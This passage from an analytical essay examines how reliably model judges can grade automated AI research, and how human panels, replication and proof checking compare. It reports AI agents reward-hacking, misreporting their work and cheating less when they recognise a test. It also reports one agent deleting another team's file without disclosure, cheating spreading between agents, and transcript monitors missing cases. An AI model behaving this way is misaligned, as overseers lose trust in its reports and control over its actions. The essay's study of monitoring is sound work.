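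Close reading also catches things that people miss when they hurry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes reviewing runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the account didn't match the code.

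Researchers can also measure a model judge's errors on cases where they already know the answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read complete records of other models' reasoning and actions and look for cheating. It tested this monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. With such figures, an analyst can correct the count:

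true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For example, if a monitor flags 5% of runs, detects 80% of known cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, the true rate of cheating is about 5.1%. However, the monitor may detect a smaller share of the kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised yet. UK AISI treats its own results as lower bounds. Nobody has comparable error rates for the REF panels.

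It is harder to show that a judge can improve research than that it can grade it. The ideal experiment would train one research agent on a model judge's score and another without it, then have experts compare their work blind. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, describes the closest result, which comes from HARPA, a system for generating hypotheses. HARPA's judge learned from the outcomes of earlier experiments to score hypotheses by how testable and well grounded they are. Human raters scored HARPA's hypotheses higher than those of other AI systems, by 0.78 points for feasibility and 0.85 for groundedness.

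This is encouraging, but HARPA's judge learned from experimental results, not from reviewers' opinions. Feasibility and groundedness are also close to what the judge rewarded, and a hypothesis can be easy to test and firmly based on earlier work without being worth pursuing.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), skilled researchers carried out ideas from both people and language models, which takes far more effort than rating proposals. The paper suggests training judges to predict whether an idea will work, or using experimental results directly as the reward. A system rewarded for results could still look for experiments that succeed easily, but it would gain less from describing them well.

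### Preference for machine-written work

Model judges may be least reliable on papers written by other models, which are most of what they would have to assess. *LLM-REVal* matched 100 human papers with machine-written ones on the same topics and had models review both. When GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the reviewer, the human paper won only 19% of the direct comparisons. Two annotators then read the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%.

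Those percentages represent 17 judgments against 10, out of 30, which is weak evidence that the human papers were better. It is stronger evidence that the large leads the reviewers gave were wrong, because people would have agreed with most of those leads if they had reflected quality. However, the pairs were chosen for having the largest gaps, and those are the cases where a reviewer is most likely to have made a mistake.

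A judge can appear to favour machine-written papers without responding to authorship. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that model reviewers give weak papers inflated ratings and are less sensitive to quality. If machine-written papers are weaker on average, leniency towards weak papers would help them most.

Xin and colleagues' results suggest that the preference depends heavily on the judge. Two experts chose the better proposal in each of 50 pairs, with one proposal written by a human and the other by a language model. GPT-5.5 made the same choice 79% of the time, but eight general reward models, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, agreed with the experts in only 8% to 41% of pairs. Random choices would have agreed in half, so most of these models consistently preferred the proposals the experts had rejected. A developer who used them to train an automated researcher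 would be rewarding it for proposals that experts consider worse.

Xin and colleagues' own judge agreed with the experts in 98% to 100% of these pairs, depending on the version. That looks too good, and the judge may have learned to recognise machine writing rather than good ideas, since its training data included pairs of human and machine proposals. If so, its accuracy could collapse once a system it rewards starts to write more like a person.

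Using more capable models as judges won't necessarily solve the problem of models preferring their own work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

### Errors that researcher and judge share

A judge without any preference for machine writing could still miss the mistakes that a similar model makes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran as a test task for the research group Epoch AI. The model limited the length of the tested models' output too strictly, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers in such a report would be accurate and the code would run, so a judge would have to identify the fault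 in the set-up, which the model that designed the experiment had failed to do.

The Center for AI Safety thinks this is the main reason its judge failed, and writes that an AI judge "inherits the same limitations" as the workers it grades. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. Noticing this requires opening the file in professional software, which current agents are bad at using. The equivalent in research would be a judge that can read a paper about a simulation but can't run the simulation.

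Searching the literature also doesn't reliably reveal whether a proposal is new. Xin and colleagues gave judges ideas that others had already published, and even judges that could look up earlier work consistently rated the ideas as novel. This is a serious gap, because an automated researcher can reproduce a published idea without leaving any record of doing so.

Model judges also learn from human judgments, including their faults. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites audits in which language models favoured highly ranked institutions. An automated researcher has no university affiliation, so biases about content would affect it more. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which models put technical soundness ahead of novelty and sometimes penalised innovative work. An automated researcher rewarded by such a judge would learn to write careful papers about small questions, as critics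 of the REF feared human academics would.

According to the survey that describes HARPA, judges trained to imitate human scores often overfit to annotators' biases or to patterns of language, so they judge unfamiliar ideas poorly. Peer review has the same weakness, and Rafols and colleagues made a similar complaint about panels and interdisciplinary work. But a REF panel has many different members, while a developer may use copies of a single judge for every paper.

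### How often agents cheat

Some high scores come from reward hacking rather than research. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

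Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate in the test.

Even 0.8% is a problem for anyone who selects by score. Suppose that a successful cheat always outscores honest work. The chance that 100 independent runs include at least one cheat is then

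1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%,

so the top-scoring run would be a cheat more often than not. At a rate of 8.0% it would almost certainly be one. A judge that caught nine cheats in ten would lower the first figure to 8%, but the second only to 55%. (Gray Swan's scenarios are not research projects, so the rates in real research could be higher or lower.)

The published rates may also be too low. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that invited cheating, but in 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a few days, but if the effect is general, a low rate on a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

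Catching a cheat doesn't always stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

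Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

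A journal that rejects a bad paper keeps it out of the literature, at least until another journal accepts it. Vaid's agents could still read rejected work, which made rejection much less useful. The natural fix is for the judge to delete rejected submissions from the shared record as well as label them. The judge would have to delete them before other agents read them, so a slow human panel could not do it alone.

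### Judges from other developers

The easiest remedy is to have one company's model judge another's, which would work well if each model mainly preferred its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether models have this preference by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five models each wrote versions of 100 paper abstracts, and then the same five chose between the machine-written and human versions.

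On average, the models chose the machine-written abstract about 61% of the time, whether or not they had written it. The estimated premium for their own work was −1.0 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The experiment would probably have detected a premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. So for these models, an outside judge would have had nearly the same bias as an inside one, like the pair of judges with shared preferences in the table.

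The models were old and included GPT-4, and the evidence is mixed. Żatuchin applied the same method to a different experiment, by Tan and colleagues, and found a premium of 15 points. In that experiment, models chose between passages as sources for answering a question, and a model's own passage was likely to agree with the answer the model would have given anyway. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that self-preference is real in newer models. Using another developer's judge is inexpensive and can do little harm, but its opinion should not be treated as fully independent.

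Rewriting the answers before judging them may help more than changing the judge. Żatuchin cites Chen and colleagues, who reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. In the selection model, halving the variance of presentation from 9 to 4.5 would raise the gain in quality from 0.76 to 0.98, about as much as adding a judge with unrelated preferences. But rewriting can't remove a preference for certain topics, and it might introduce errors.

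### Experts on random samples

Human experts can't read every paper, but they can check the judge by grading a random sample. Suppose that an expert panel's grades correlate with quality at 0.75, the correlation that the 2021 NeurIPS experiment implied between a committee's judgments and the experts' shared view, and that the panel's errors are unrelated to the judge's. When presentation comes to dominate the judge's scores in the selection model, the correlation between judge and panel falls from 0.43 to 0.23. If the developer already knows the earlier correlation accurately, a sample of about 150 papers would detect this fall about 80% of the time. The sample doesn't need to be larger if the system writes a million papers instead of a thousand.

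The experts have to read a random sample of papers. If they read only the papers with the highest scores, as they did at Agents4Science, they can't find out what the judge wrongly rejected. They also shouldn't see the judge's scores, or their agreement with the judge will mean as little as it did when Italian reviewers could see the citation counts. If the experts' grades become part of the reward, the system will have a reason to adapt to the experts too.

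Experts can also limit their checks to the cases that a model flags. NIST, the American standards agency, searched records of agents' work with a transcript-review tool and had people confirm each reported case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms with little human effort, but people don't review the cases that the tool misses. They could estimate roughly how many there are by checking a random sample of unflagged runs.

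A panel checks whether a judge still agrees with experts, which is not quite the same as checking whether it identifies good research. Experts may also favour polished writing and fashionable topics, in which case their errors will resemble the judge's, and agreement could stay high while research quality falls.

### Replication and proof

Repeating an experiment with new data or newly written code gives information that presentation can't influence. Running the original code again shows only that it produced the reported numbers. A rerun would not have exposed the fault in GPT-6 Astra's pilot, because the same limit on output would have caused the same failures.

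Even poor replications can be more useful than a judge that a system has adapted to. Suppose a replication measures quality with a noise variance of 3, so that its correlation with quality is only 0.5. If the developer replicated ten randomly chosen papers and kept the best, the gain would be 1.54 × 0.5, or 0.77 standard deviations. That is as much as the adapted system gained when the judge chose among 100 papers. Whether ten replications take more resources than 100 model reviews depends on the field. The replications may take an afternoon for small machine learning experiments, but years for clinical trials.

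A result can replicate without mattering to anyone. If developers rewarded only replication, the safest strategy for an automated researcher would be to report large, obvious effects that were already partly known.

Mathematics has the strongest check. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so style and reputation do not affect the result. This takes so little computation that every proof a system writes can be checked. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, which can be difficult when the definitions are new.

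Checking a proof doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving. An automated researcher could produce an unlimited number of correct theorems, most of them uninteresting, so a developer who wanted the interesting ones would have to score them for importance. The choices are again to use a model judge, ask a panel of mathematicians, or wait to see whether anyone cites the theorems.
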